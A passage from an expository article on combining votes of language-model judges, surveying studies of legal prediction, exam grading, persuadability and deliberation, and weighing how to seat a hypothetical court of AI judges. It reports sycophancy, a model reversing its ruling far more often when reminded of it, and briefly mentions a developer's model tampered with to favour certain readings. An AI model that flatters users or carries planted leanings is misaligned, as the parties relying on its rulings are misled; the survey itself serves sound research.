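|---|---|---|---|---|
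| Relevance | 80 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Toxicity | 69 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Summaries | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 |

These gains are far larger than any in Kohli's comparison, and the ICML version, with a larger panel, reports gains of similar size. The tables don't include the best single judge, so they don't show whether the panel did better than that judge alone. The method also needs many votes to learn from, and these runs used between 1,000 and 3,000 items. Separate $W$ values for nine judges require estimating 90 numbers, and a court's early docket would not contain enough cases for that.

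A theorem in Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, sets a limit for a simpler kind of dependence. They suppose that every judge's error depends partly on a hidden difficulty that all judges share, with a correlation $\rho$ between any two judges' hidden values. (This figure is usually higher than the error correlation it produces.) For judges of accuracy $\alpha$, the error of the best possible counting rule approaches

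$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the panel grows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and the average $\rho$ of 0.55 that they measured on medical questions, no number of judges gets the error below 12.8%. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the best rule's error can fall to zero in a different situation, where judges align strongly when one answer is right and weakly when the other is. Better counting can therefore recover a lot when the pattern of agreement depends on the right answer, and much less when the judges simply find the same questions hard.

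### Averages, medians and corrupted scores

When a panel returns scores, a single faulty score can also distort the average, for example when five members rate the strength of an argument from 0 to 10.

| Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7.2 | 7 |
| 6, 7, 7, 8, and a 0 that the software recorded for an unreadable reply | 5.6 | 7 |
| 6, 7, 7, 8, and an 80 from a member that scored out of 100 | 21.6 | 7 |
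| 6, 7, 7, and two zeros | 4.0 | 6 |
| 6, 7, and three zeros | 2.6 | 0 |

If one member of a five-member panel gives a faulty score, the mean shifts by a fifth of that score's error, so a large enough error can shift it by any amount. The median stays within the range of the sound scores as long as fewer than half of the scores are faulty.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, a paper at an ICML workshop, prove this for panels of model judges and propose the geometric median. When each member scores several qualities at once, such as accuracy and clarity, its scores form a point $\hat y_i$, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

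$$\hat y = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z - \hat y_i \rVert$$

For a single score, this is the ordinary median. When members score several qualities, it also gives little weight to a member whose scores look normal individually but are unusual in combination, such as the minimum for accuracy and the maximum for clarity.

Faulty scores do occur. Across thirteen models, software failed to read 0.59% of replies on one benchmark and 3.38% on another, and the smallest model failed on 33% of one set. Acharya and colleagues deliberately corrupted scores in panels of three. In their most dramatic result, they replaced 40% of the scores with values that were mostly far outside the scale of 0 to 4. The typical error was about 4,951 for the mean and about 9.2 for the geometric median. An error of 9.2 is still useless on that scale, and it is that large because more than a third of panels have two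 or three corrupted members at 40% corruption. Rejecting scores outside the scale would have prevented most of the damage to both.

In the more realistic test, which kept corrupted scores within the scale, 30% of members' scores were set to the minimum or maximum. The geometric median of three small models' scores had a typical error of 1.18, compared with about 1.45 for the mean. Without corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% larger than the mean's. The mean was slightly better when the faults were ordinary noise around the right score.

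A court that votes "affirm" or "reverse" already has this protection, since the majority verdict is the median of the votes. Robust counting would matter if members had to give a number, such as the size of a penalty. Robust counting doesn't protect against shared errors, because if five of nine members misread a clause in the same way, their misreading determines the median.

### Replacing strong members that err together

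Replacing some of a panel's members can make it more accurate even if the new ones are weaker. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time but always vote alike, so their majority is also right 80% of the time. Replacing two of them with judges that are right 70% of the time and make errors independently raises the majority's accuracy to 82.6%. If the replacements are right only 65% of the time, the majority's accuracy is 78.7%, lower than the original panel's.

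Li and colleagues looked for such replacements among their 32 models. On each of four question sets, they scored all 201,376 possible panels of five and all 3,365,856 panels of seven. They started from the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. Of the resulting panels that were more accurate than the original, they chose the one with the greatest variety, which they measured by counting the different ways its members depart from human opinion. Variety rose by between 24.8% and 56.0%, and accuracy by between 0.10 and 1.10 percentage points. The removed models ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the added models between 15th and 32nd.

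| Question set | Panel size | Accuracy of the most accurate models (%) | Gain when chosen for variety (points) | Gain when chosen for accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 5 | 73.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| | 7 | 72.15 | 0.20 | 2.35 |
| SNLI | 5 | 86.85 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| | 7 | 85.90 | 1.10 | 2.70 |
| AlphaNLI | 5 | 93.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| | 7 | 93.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 68.50 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
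| | 7 | 68.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

A gain of 0.10 points is one question in a thousand. Li and colleagues scored the panels on the same questions they had used to choose them. Some of the 3,645 candidate panels of five and 6,475 of seven would look better by luck, so the gains on new questions would probably be smaller.

Kohli also removed one judge at a time from the panel of nine, and accuracy on MNLI rose in six of the nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Most of these changes were under one point, and a panel of eight can tie, so only the Gemini result is reasonably firm.

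### Choosing members by the information they add

Turkmen and colleagues choose members one at a time by how much each new vote would reduce uncertainty about the right answer. They measure this reduction as mutual information, in bits. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers starts with one bit of uncertainty. A judge that is right 80% of the time removes 0.278 bits. A second judge that always votes with the first removes nothing more, while an independent judge that is right 70% of the time removes another 0.077 bits. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if all errors are independent, the best panel consists of the most accurate models, so choosing by accuracy alone fails only when errors are correlated.

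They tested this on 8,366 yes-or-no statements made from medical exam questions, with twelve models to choose from. Panels of five had the following average error rates on statements held back from the selection:

| How the five members were chosen | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 17.0% |
| Most information added | 16.3% |

In one run, the most accurate model, GPT-5-chat, had an error rate of 16.9% alone, and adding the next four most accurate models brought no benefit. Four of those five models came from OpenAI. The information rule chose two OpenAI models along with Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Gemini was right only 72.9% of the time. A rule that penalised overlap between votes gave too little weight to accuracy and did worse. It chose two models with accuracies of 66% and 67% early on, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

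Turkmen and colleagues combined the models' votes with a lookup table that records which answer was right more often for each pattern of votes. Five models can produce 32 patterns, but thirteen can produce 8,192. On a set of general-knowledge questions with 8,000 statements to learn from, the table had too few examples of most patterns to be reliable. The panel of all thirteen models had an error rate of about 17.1%, while GPT-4.1 alone was wrong on 15.0% in one run.

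### Choosing without reference answers

Accuracy weights and both selection methods need many reference answers. Li and colleagues used 1,000 questions per set, and Turkmen and colleagues used about 6,700 statements to choose their medical panels. A smaller set would often not show which candidates are more accurate. With 300 questions, the measured accuracy of a judge that is right 70% of the time has a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points, and Kohli's nine judges were all within 7.4 points of one another. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose the voting method too, before applying it to new material.

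In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues infer each judge's reliability from its comparisons between pairs of texts, without using reference answers. Their method ranked texts better than plain averaging on several benchmarks. The reliability estimates correlated strongly with how consistent a judge was, for example whether it avoided preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But a judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example if it always prefers the longer text.

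Agreement between judges is equally ambiguous. Two judges who are each 90% accurate and err independently agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. Two judges who are each 70% accurate also agree on 82% if they are both wrong on 21% of the questions. A designer who saw only the weaker pair's votes and assumed that the judges were equally accurate and erred independently would estimate each judge's accuracy at 90%, which is 20 points too high.

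## How model judges and panels do on legal questions

In law, some studies of model judges have reference answers and others do not, and they measure three different things:

- **Grading.** The judge marks a text, such as a student's essay, against a model solution or a marking scheme. A high score means that it marks much as the experts do.
- **Predicting.** The judge reads a real dispute and picks a winner, and the researchers count the verdict as right if the real court picked the same one. A high score means that the judge agrees with that court.
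- **Deciding.** The judge rules on a question that divides competent lawyers. Without a reference answer, researchers can only compare its rulings with those of human judges, or check whether the verdict changes with things that shouldn't matter, such as which side's argument comes first.

Most research on legal panels concerns grading or questions with an official answer. A court for a founding text would have to decide cases, so these results carry over only in part.

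### Repeating and rewording a question

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested language models' predictions on 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one of the three judges dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. The researchers told it to change the names, make both sides equally strong and give no hint of the outcome. Three models then judged each summary 20 times at temperature zero, choosing the party that should win.

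| Model | Questions on which the 20 verdicts differed | Verdicts that matched the court's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

o1 itself, which runs only at a temperature of 1, gave differing verdicts on 14 of the 50 questions it received. A legal expert read pairs of replies in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had simply weighed the arguments differently. In a free-speech case, for example, the verdict depended on whether a restriction on business went further than necessary, and different runs answered that differently. A party who read only the court's opinion would have no way of knowing that the next run might have gone the other way.

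The three models were unstable on mostly different questions. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance, and the correlation between any two models' stability was only 0.12 to 0.18. A split among samples from one model is therefore little evidence of whether other models would split on the same question. If a court published the vote count of a one-model panel to show how contested a case was, the count would mostly reflect which model the court used.

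Newer models seem more consistent, although the only figures come from a different measure. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis gave model judges the facts and legal issue from each of 15 split appeals, without any arguments. With the larger of two reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned its more common verdict 97% of the time, GPT-5.1 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%.

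A model's answer can also change when a question is reworded, as legal scholar Jonathan Choi found when he asked ChatGPT five legal questions in 2,000 wordings each. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law review article, argues that judges should not yet use language models to interpret legal texts, partly because the method may not be consistent and reproducible enough. Voting can make it more reproducible, but studies comparing models with courts suggest that inconsistency is a smaller problem than disagreement with the courts.

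### Agreement with the court and with one another

The three models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study matched the court about half the time. The researchers report margins of error of about one point, and conclude that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance and Gemini did worse. They calculated those margins as if the 10,000 runs per model were independent, but the runs cover only 500 questions, and repeated runs on a question mostly give the same answer. A margin based on the number of questions would be roughly four points, so chance could plausibly explain all three results.

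A low score here is weak evidence of poor legal judgment, because the court was divided and the summaries presented both sides as equally strong, which removed much of what might have persuaded the real judges. Two thirds of the judges on each of these human panels voted for the outcome, so a judge picked at random from a panel would match it two thirds of the time, but that judge heard the full case and helped to decide it.

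Suttle and Lillis found a similar result for newer models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on 15 cases. When a model had a clear preference for one party, that party had won in the real court in 6 of 13 cases for Claude, 6 of 12 for Gemini and 5 of 11 for GPT-5.1.

The older models agreed with one another far more than with the court:

| Pair | Same verdict | Implied error correlation |
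|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 79.3% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 71.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 70.0% | 0.41 |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. GPT-4o and Claude were wrong on 46.1% and 47.1% of runs, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 21.7%. Their actual rate of agreement implies that both were wrong on 36.2%, which gives a phi of 0.58. The three correlations average 0.48, almost the same as the 0.47 that Liu measured between models from different developers on mathematics and science questions. This is one of the few estimates of error correlation on legal material, and it suggests that models' errors are correlated on legal questions too.

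The agreement rates also show how often the three models would be unanimous. When three voters choose between two parties, either all three pairs agree or exactly one pair does. The three agreement rates therefore add up to 1 plus twice the chance of unanimity, $U$:

$$U = \frac{0.793 + 0.717 + 0.700 - 1}{2} \approx 0.605$$

A mixed panel of these models would have been unanimous in about 60% of cases, all of which had divided the human judges. The pairwise figures imply that the unanimous verdicts matched the court's somewhere between 42% and 57% of the time. A three-to-nothing vote was therefore poor evidence that a case was clear.

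Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the models may have agreed because the summaries favoured one side in some cases, or because the models learned to reason alike from similar legal texts and training methods. If the summaries caused the agreement, the clerk who summarises the file for an AI court would have more influence than any one of its members.

Predicting the outcome of a whole case also differs from interpreting a clause. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) points out that a prediction must account for every issue in the case. It adds that nothing indicates Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases that depended on the meaning of words. There is less evidence on interpretation. Scher's *Beyond Words* (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal text at issue was ambiguous in eight cases from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. The model disagreed with the court in half of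 them, but with only eight cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

### How far advocates move a verdict

Suttle and Lillis studied how judges decide cases, using 15 appeals, five each from the United States, from England and Wales, and from Ireland. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Each judge heard two different advocates, each equally likely to argue either side of a case. If the quality of advocacy had no effect, every advocate would win half the time.

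Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. The table shows six of the 20 set-ups. The second column gives the stronger advocate's win rate in the pairing with the largest gap. The third gives the share of verdicts that changed when the researchers swapped the order of the parties. For the last two columns, the judge ruled without any argument, then read an argument for the side it had ruled against, either alone or after a reminder of its ruling.

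| Judge | Stronger advocate wins | Changed when order reversed | Changed by the opposing argument alone | Changed when also shown its earlier ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 87% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5-nano | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

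The first five rows show the setting with more reasoning, and the last row shows the setting with the least. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last three columns because Google had withdrawn the older version.

GPT-5-nano changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the order of the parties changed, whereas random verdicts would change in 50%. Yet it seemed to be the judge least swayed by good advocacy. Suttle and Lillis therefore warn that a judge can seem resistant to advocacy either because it has a firm view or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. Swapping the order of the arguments helps to distinguish the two.

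Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling in 11% of cases when given only the opposing argument, but in 55% when the prompt also contained its earlier ruling. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to go along with the user. A court that invited objections to a draft ruling could reduce the problem by sending the objections and the original arguments to the model in a fresh session, without the draft. This wouldn't help with every model, since GPT-5.1, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek were less likely to change a ruling when the prompt included it.

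If all the members of a panel find the same advocate more convincing, adding members would not remove that advocate's advantage, and a majority vote can amplify it. Such agreement seems likely, because in most set-ups the gap was widest between the same two advocates, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. If nine members each independently sided with the stronger advocate 72% of the time, their majority would do so 92% of the time. Members' votes are correlated, so the real figure would probably lie between 72% and 92%.

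Some of that advantage may be legitimate, because a better advocate may raise a point the judge would have missed. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself that had also read the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. The margins were small, and only one was statistically significant on its own, so legal content seems to explain part of the persuasion, but perhaps not much.

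Suttle and Lillis recorded the party named on the last line of each reply as the winner, but noticed that this name occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it. They did not check all 24,000 replies, so it is unknown how often this happened. A court could have a person compare each opinion with its recorded vote.

### Cases that human judges had also decided

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated war-crimes appeal, this time with GPT-4o as the judge. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the study, the appeal came from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment used four versions of the appeal, varying whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

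Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had responded similarly, while the professional judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked. They describe the model as a formalist.

This experiment doesn't show whether the judges or the model ruled better. More samples of GPT-4o would reproduce its leaning towards precedent, and Posner and Saran tested no other model that might offset it. For a founding text, choosing between formalists and judges who respond to circumstances partly means choosing what kind of court to have.

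Other experiments found that models vary less than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* reports that sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude varied significantly less than those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. Psychologists led by Pekka Santtila had GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet act as jurors in sexual assault cases. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models were more consistent than human jurors and needed more evidence to convict, but showed the same psychological biases.

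Consistency makes like cases come out alike, which is valuable in sentencing, but a majority vote seldom corrects a bias that the models share.

### An exam for judges

Exams for professional lawyers test how well a model writes judgments and how well it marks them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, on the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. In some tests, the models could search a store of legal texts.

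The models scored satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part, which the official committee marked. Karp and colleagues found problems including invented material, wrong citations of legal provisions and weak arguments. Their system's results had looked good on the five earlier exams they used to tune it.

Language models also graded the written answers, and their grades often differed from the committee's. A court that relied only on models to grade other models' rulings might have passed judgments that the committee failed.

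Giving models the text of the law is an obvious remedy for wrong citations, but it helped only modestly in *GPBam*, the collection of German public-law exam problems. Seven models wrote full legal opinions with and without the statutes cited in the reference solutions, and having almost all of those statutes raised their scores by 2 to 6 points out of 100. The best of 32 models scored 76 without the statutes. A founding text is much shorter than a body of statutes, and a model can read all of it at once, but the result still suggests that much of the difficulty lies in applying the law.

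### Pooling three markers

The best evidence for mixed panels in law comes from grading. Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GradeLegal*, had 27 models mark 87 German exam scripts on the official scale from 0 to 18. There were 71 criminal-law scripts, all on one case, and 16 public-law scripts on another. Agreement with the expert's marks is measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a gap in proportion to its square:

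$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D}{D_0}$$

Here $D$ is the average squared gap between the model's mark and the expert's, and $D_0$ is what that average would be if the two sets of marks were paired at random. A value of 1 means identical marks, and 0 means agreement no better than random pairing. GPT-5 reached 0.911 on the public-law scripts when its prompt included both a sample solution and a marking scheme, and it reached 0.599 on the criminal-law scripts. If its marks had the same average and spread as the experts', these values correspond to typical gaps of about 1.7 and 3.2 points.

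The prompt had a large effect. With only a brief instruction to mark the script, GPT-5's kappa on public law was 0.576, and many models scored close to zero. Adding the marking scheme alone raised GPT-5's kappa to 0.846, and adding the sample solution alone raised it to 0.793. Al Zubaer and colleagues conclude that an explicit link between legal quality and points helps a model more than a detailed example of a good answer. A court would have no marking scheme, but its charter could list questions that every member must answer before voting.

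Al Zubaer and colleagues then formed two panels of three models with published weights. The large panel was Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and the small panel was GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3-30B. They combined each panel's marks by taking the median or the lowest. The table shows the results with the fullest prompt.

| Panel | Criminal law: best member | Criminal law: panel | Public law: best member | Public law: panel |
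|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models, median mark | 0.453 | 0.467 | 0.790 | 0.881 |
| Small models, median mark | 0.336 | 0.365 | 0.789 | 0.767 |
| Small models, lowest mark | 0.336 | 0.488 | 0.789 | 0.829 |

The largest gain over the best member was 0.15, from taking the lowest of the small models' marks on criminal law. Taking the median of the same marks gained only 0.03. The lowest mark probably did better because it offset a shared tendency to mark too generously. Even the large panel's median was at least two points too high on 53.5% of the criminal-law scripts.

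Taking the lowest vote on a yes-or-no ruling is a unanimity rule, because a single "no" decides the case. It would improve accuracy only if the members wrongly said "yes" much more often than "no". A court might know whether its members err this way on exam marks, but it could hardly know this about its own rulings.

The large models' median gained 0.09 on public law, which looks more like the effect of averaging out separate errors, because the three members were almost equally good, at 0.785 to 0.790. With a weaker prompt that included only the sample solution, the same panel's median scored 0.494 on public law, below its best member's 0.600. The other two members scored 0.423 and 0.450 and, as in other panels of unequal members, could outvote the strongest.

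GPT-5 alone had a higher kappa than either panel in both subjects. *GPBam*, which shares authors with this study, cites the gain of 0.15 as an advantage over any single model, but that gain was only over the panel's own best member. The panels make more sense for a university that must keep students' work on its own computers and so cannot use GPT-5. Al Zubaer and colleagues call the public-law results preliminary because they come from 16 scripts. The gain of 0.15 is also the largest among many combinations of panel, rule, prompt and subject.

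The experts' marks are an imperfect standard too. According to *GPBam*, when many markers grade the same law-exam answer, the harshest and most generous marks differ by 6.47 points on average. How closely a panel agrees with an expert may therefore depend on which professor did the marking.

### Deliberation among copies of one model

Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, tested whether discussion improves answers to legal questions. Every participant was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, so this is a study of one-model panels and not of mixed ones. They compared a single call to the model with three set-ups:

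- **Debate.** Three copies answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own twice, and then vote. This takes nine calls.
- **Courtroom.** One copy argues for "yes", another argues for "no", the first replies, and a third copy decides. This takes four calls.
- **Critics.** One copy answers and then defends or revises its answer against four critical characters, all played by a second copy. This takes three to seven calls.

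The questions were all yes-or-no and had official answers. Four sets of 250 questions covered Swiss and international law exams, the Japanese bar exam, US tax law, and privacy policies. A fifth set covered general logic. This task falls between grading and predicting because the models solve the problems themselves, but the answers come from an exam or a statute rather than a disputed ruling.

None of the set-ups was significantly better than a single call, and the average scores for all four methods were within 1.5 points of one another. Each set-up changed the single call's answer on roughly 7.5% to 10% of the questions. Because the questions were yes-or-no, each change either corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one. The debate was right on 51.9% of the questions where it differed from the single call, a net gain of about four questions out of 1,250. The courtroom was right on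 47.0% and the critics on 42.6%, so both introduced more errors than they corrected.

The researchers also tested voting and discussion separately on the 250 privacy questions. Three copies that voted without discussion answered four more questions correctly than the single call, and ten copies answered three more. Three copies that debated for two rounds answered seven more. These differences are too small to show that discussion helps.

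Steging and colleagues saw some promise on questions where the literal and practical readings conflict. One privacy policy covered any information that indicates the position of a device, and the question was whether this includes location data from Wi-Fi. A single call produced the answer no because the clause doesn't mention Wi-Fi, but all three set-ups produced the official answer, yes. In the debate, though, some copies supported their answers with irrelevant details. Courts that interpret a founding text often face the same choice, so the example is relevant, but it is only one question from a small sample that the researchers read closely.

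### No direct comparison on legal decisions

None of these studies compares a one-model panel with a mixed panel on legal decisions. Steging and colleagues used copies of one model throughout. Al Zubaer and colleagues ran every model three times on each script but scored the runs separately instead of pooling them, so we can't tell from their results whether three runs of Mistral Large 3 would have matched the panel of three models. The closest evidence comes from comparisons on mathematics and general knowledge, and their results conflict.

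Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected 20 verdicts from each of three models on the same 500 appeals, which is the kind of data such a comparison needs. They report how often each pair of models agreed but not how often a majority of the three matched the court. Based on their figures, that majority could have matched the court anywhere from 44% to 63% of the time. The best single model matched it 53.9% of the time, so a mixed panel could have been clearly better than that model or clearly worse than all three.

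## Seating a court of several AI judges

No known experiment compares different AI benches on the same founding text. Any advice on how to seat such a court is therefore an inference from results on other tasks. Suppose that the court has nine votes, decides by majority, and rules on whether a rule is valid or invalid under its founding text. Its designers could fill the bench in three ways:

- **One-model bench.** A single model judges the case nine times.
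- **Nine-model bench.** Nine models from nine developers vote once each.
- **Three-model bench.** Three models from three developers judge the case three times each. The majority of a model's three answers becomes its one vote, so the court counts three votes.

### A calculation for the three benches

The models of voting set out earlier give a rough idea of how these benches would differ. Suppose every language model is right on 70% of cases, and the error correlation is 0.68 between two samples from one model and 0.47 between samples from two developers' models. Liu measured these average correlations on mathematics and science questions. The verdicts of three older models on split US appeals imply a similar correlation for different developers, 0.48.

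The beta-binomial model gives the accuracy of the one-model and nine-model benches directly. The three-model bench needs a second level, because its samples come in groups. Each case has a shared success rate $\phi$, and each model $i$ has its own rate $\theta_i$ scattered around it:

$$\phi \sim \text{Beta}\big(pc,\ (1-p)c\big), \qquad \theta_i \sim \text{Beta}\big(\kappa\phi,\ \kappa(1-\phi)\big), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\rho_w}{\rho_w-\rho_b}$$

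Here $\rho_w$ is the correlation within one model, $\rho_b$ is the correlation between models, and $c$ is $1/\rho_b - 1$. With the values above, $\kappa$ is 1.52. A larger $\kappa$ would keep the models closer together on each case.

| | One-model bench | Nine-model bench | Three-model bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rulings | 70.8% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| Same ruling when the case is rerun | 94% | 92% | 92% |
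| Votes held by one developer | 9 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| Chance that an evenly balanced case goes to the side that one developer's model always favours | 100% | 64% | 75% |
| Cases decided unanimously | 65% | 44% | 69% |
| Unanimous rulings that are right | 79% | 86% | 79% |

The benches are less than two points apart in accuracy, so small differences between their members would change the order. If the models on the three-model bench were on average one point more accurate than the nine, that bench would be more accurate than the nine-model bench. This could easily happen, because a court that needs models from nine developers has to go further down the list of good models than one that needs three. The one-model bench would need a model nearly two points better than the average of the nine.

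The one-model bench's rulings are slightly more repeatable from run to run because all nine samples estimate the same model's leaning. The figures assume every member votes at an ordinary temperature. The nine-model bench doesn't need random variation within each model, so it can run its members at a low temperature. If only 5% of its members' votes then changed from one run to the next, its rulings would repeat about 95% of the time. The three-model bench has less room to lower the temperature, because three identical samples from a model are no better than one.

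**Exposure to one developer.** A developer's model may favour certain readings because of its training or because someone has tampered with it. On the one-model bench, that leaning decides every close case. To guarantee a result, an attacker would need to control five developers' models on the nine-model bench, but only two on the three-model bench. These counts assume that the models are separate, but models from different developers may not be, since some are adapted from others. The same arithmetic applies to a model's preference for briefs it wrote.

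**Unanimous rulings.** A nine-to-nothing ruling from a one-model bench mainly shows an outsider that the model is consistent on that case. The same vote from nine developers' models is better evidence that the ruling is right, though 14% of those rulings would still be wrong. On the three-model bench, a three-to-nothing vote can hide disagreement among the nine underlying samples. All nine would agree in about 51% of cases, and those rulings would be right 83% of the time. The court should therefore publish the samples along with the votes.

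These results favour the nine-model bench where nine comparably good models exist and the three-model bench otherwise, but the accuracy figures are too close to settle the choice. The stronger reason to mix developers is that the one-model bench gives every vote to a single company's model, and nobody outside the court could tell from the vote count whether that model had a leaning.

### Why a ruling of valid or invalid narrows the gap

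Mixed panels have done best on problems with many possible answers. When Liu enlarged a panel from two models to six, its average accuracy on the competition mathematics set AIME-2024 rose from 41% to 73%. Mixed panels lose part of this advantage when judges can only rule valid or invalid, because all the wrong votes on a case go to the same answer. They then benefit only from their members making mistakes on different cases.

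A court could recover some of the lost information by asking each member which clause decides the case and how it reads that clause. Suppose six of nine members vote "invalid", three because of clause 2, two because of clause 5 and one because of clause 7. The rule is struck down, but no reading of the text has a majority. The ruling would look much firmer if all six had relied on the same reading of clause 2.

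No one has tested whether agreement on reasons predicts sound rulings. It may not, because different models often choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice tests and might also settle on the same wrong clause. Someone would also have to judge whether two readings of a clause are the same, which is harder than matching two numbers. Still, the reasons would help a court pick out cases for human review, even if they never changed the verdict.

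### A mixed bench as insurance

In theory, a court could avoid voting by appointing the model that interprets its text best. To find that model, it would need a set of cases with agreed rulings, and a new court has none for the disputes that matter most. Scores on other tasks are a weak guide. On the MNLI sentence pairs in Kohli's experiment, GPT-4o, which someone might have appointed because it was well known, was right on 64.6%, eighth among nine judges, while the panel was right on 72.0%.

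Suppose the nine candidates' accuracies on the court's real cases run from 62% to 78% in steps of two points, but nobody knows which candidate has which accuracy. A one-model bench would decide between about 62% and 79% of cases correctly, depending on which model the designers happened to pick. A nine-model bench would decide roughly 73% correctly, whichever candidates were best. By seating all nine, the designers give up the chance of 79% to avoid the risk of 62%.

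On another of Kohli's question sets, the panel was 6.5 points less accurate than its best member. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much the designers know about the candidates. If tests on settled cases showed one model well ahead, it would be reasonable to give that model more weight, but if the candidates were within a few points of one another, the tests would probably not identify the best. Liu defends panels partly because designers rarely know the best member in advance.

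Insurance of this kind covers only the errors that members make separately, not those that all nine candidates share.

### The objection that constitutional questions have no correct answer

The first row of the table assumes that each ruling is right or wrong. Jury theorems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, concern the ability of groups to make correct decisions. But if a founding text promises "fair treatment" and judges disagree about whether a new fee is fair, there may be no correct decision for the majority to find. Some legal philosophers hold that even a hard case has one best answer, which judges may fail to see. Others hold that the text sometimes doesn't settle the case, and the judge then has to choose.

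On the second view, neither a member's accuracy nor the majority's has any meaning in such cases, so a court can't claim that nine votes make its ruling more likely to be right. The objection doesn't affect the rows about reruns and developers. Two parties with the same dispute should get the same ruling even if the law would have allowed either outcome, and a company should not be able to settle a contested question for everyone by training its model one way. The case for a mixed bench then rests on fairness and on spreading power, as it often does for human courts.

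The objection also has limits. Many disputes about a founding text depend on questions that have answers, such as whether an amendment received the required number of votes. Even in a hard case, some rulings are clearly bad because they rely on a clause that doesn't exist or ignore one that applies.

Error correlation needs a new definition where "wrong" has no meaning. The phi coefficient works for any event that either happens or doesn't, so it need not count errors. A court could use it for three events:

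- **An arbitrary change of verdict.** The member changes its vote when the court changes only the order of the arguments or the wording of the question. At least one of the two votes then depended on something other than the merits.
- **A false statement about the text or the record.** The member misquotes a clause, or misstates what a party argued.
- **A departure from human judges.** The member votes against the view that most of a group of human judges took of the same case. This is no proof of error, but it shows where models read the text differently from people.

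Suppose reversing the order of the arguments changes the votes of two models in 10% of cases each. If those changes were independent, both models would change their votes in 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both would change in 5.5%. A panel whose members all change their votes on the same cases does little to reduce the advantage of arguing first, whether or not the cases have correct answers.

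### What a court can still measure

Before the court opens, its designers could write test cases that everyone who accepts the founding text would decide the same way. For example, if the text requires a two-thirds vote to amend it, an amendment that passed with 60% is invalid. The judges' errors on these cases would give a first estimate of their accuracy and of how correlated their errors are. About 200 cases may be enough to estimate the correlation, since Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized at about that many questions.

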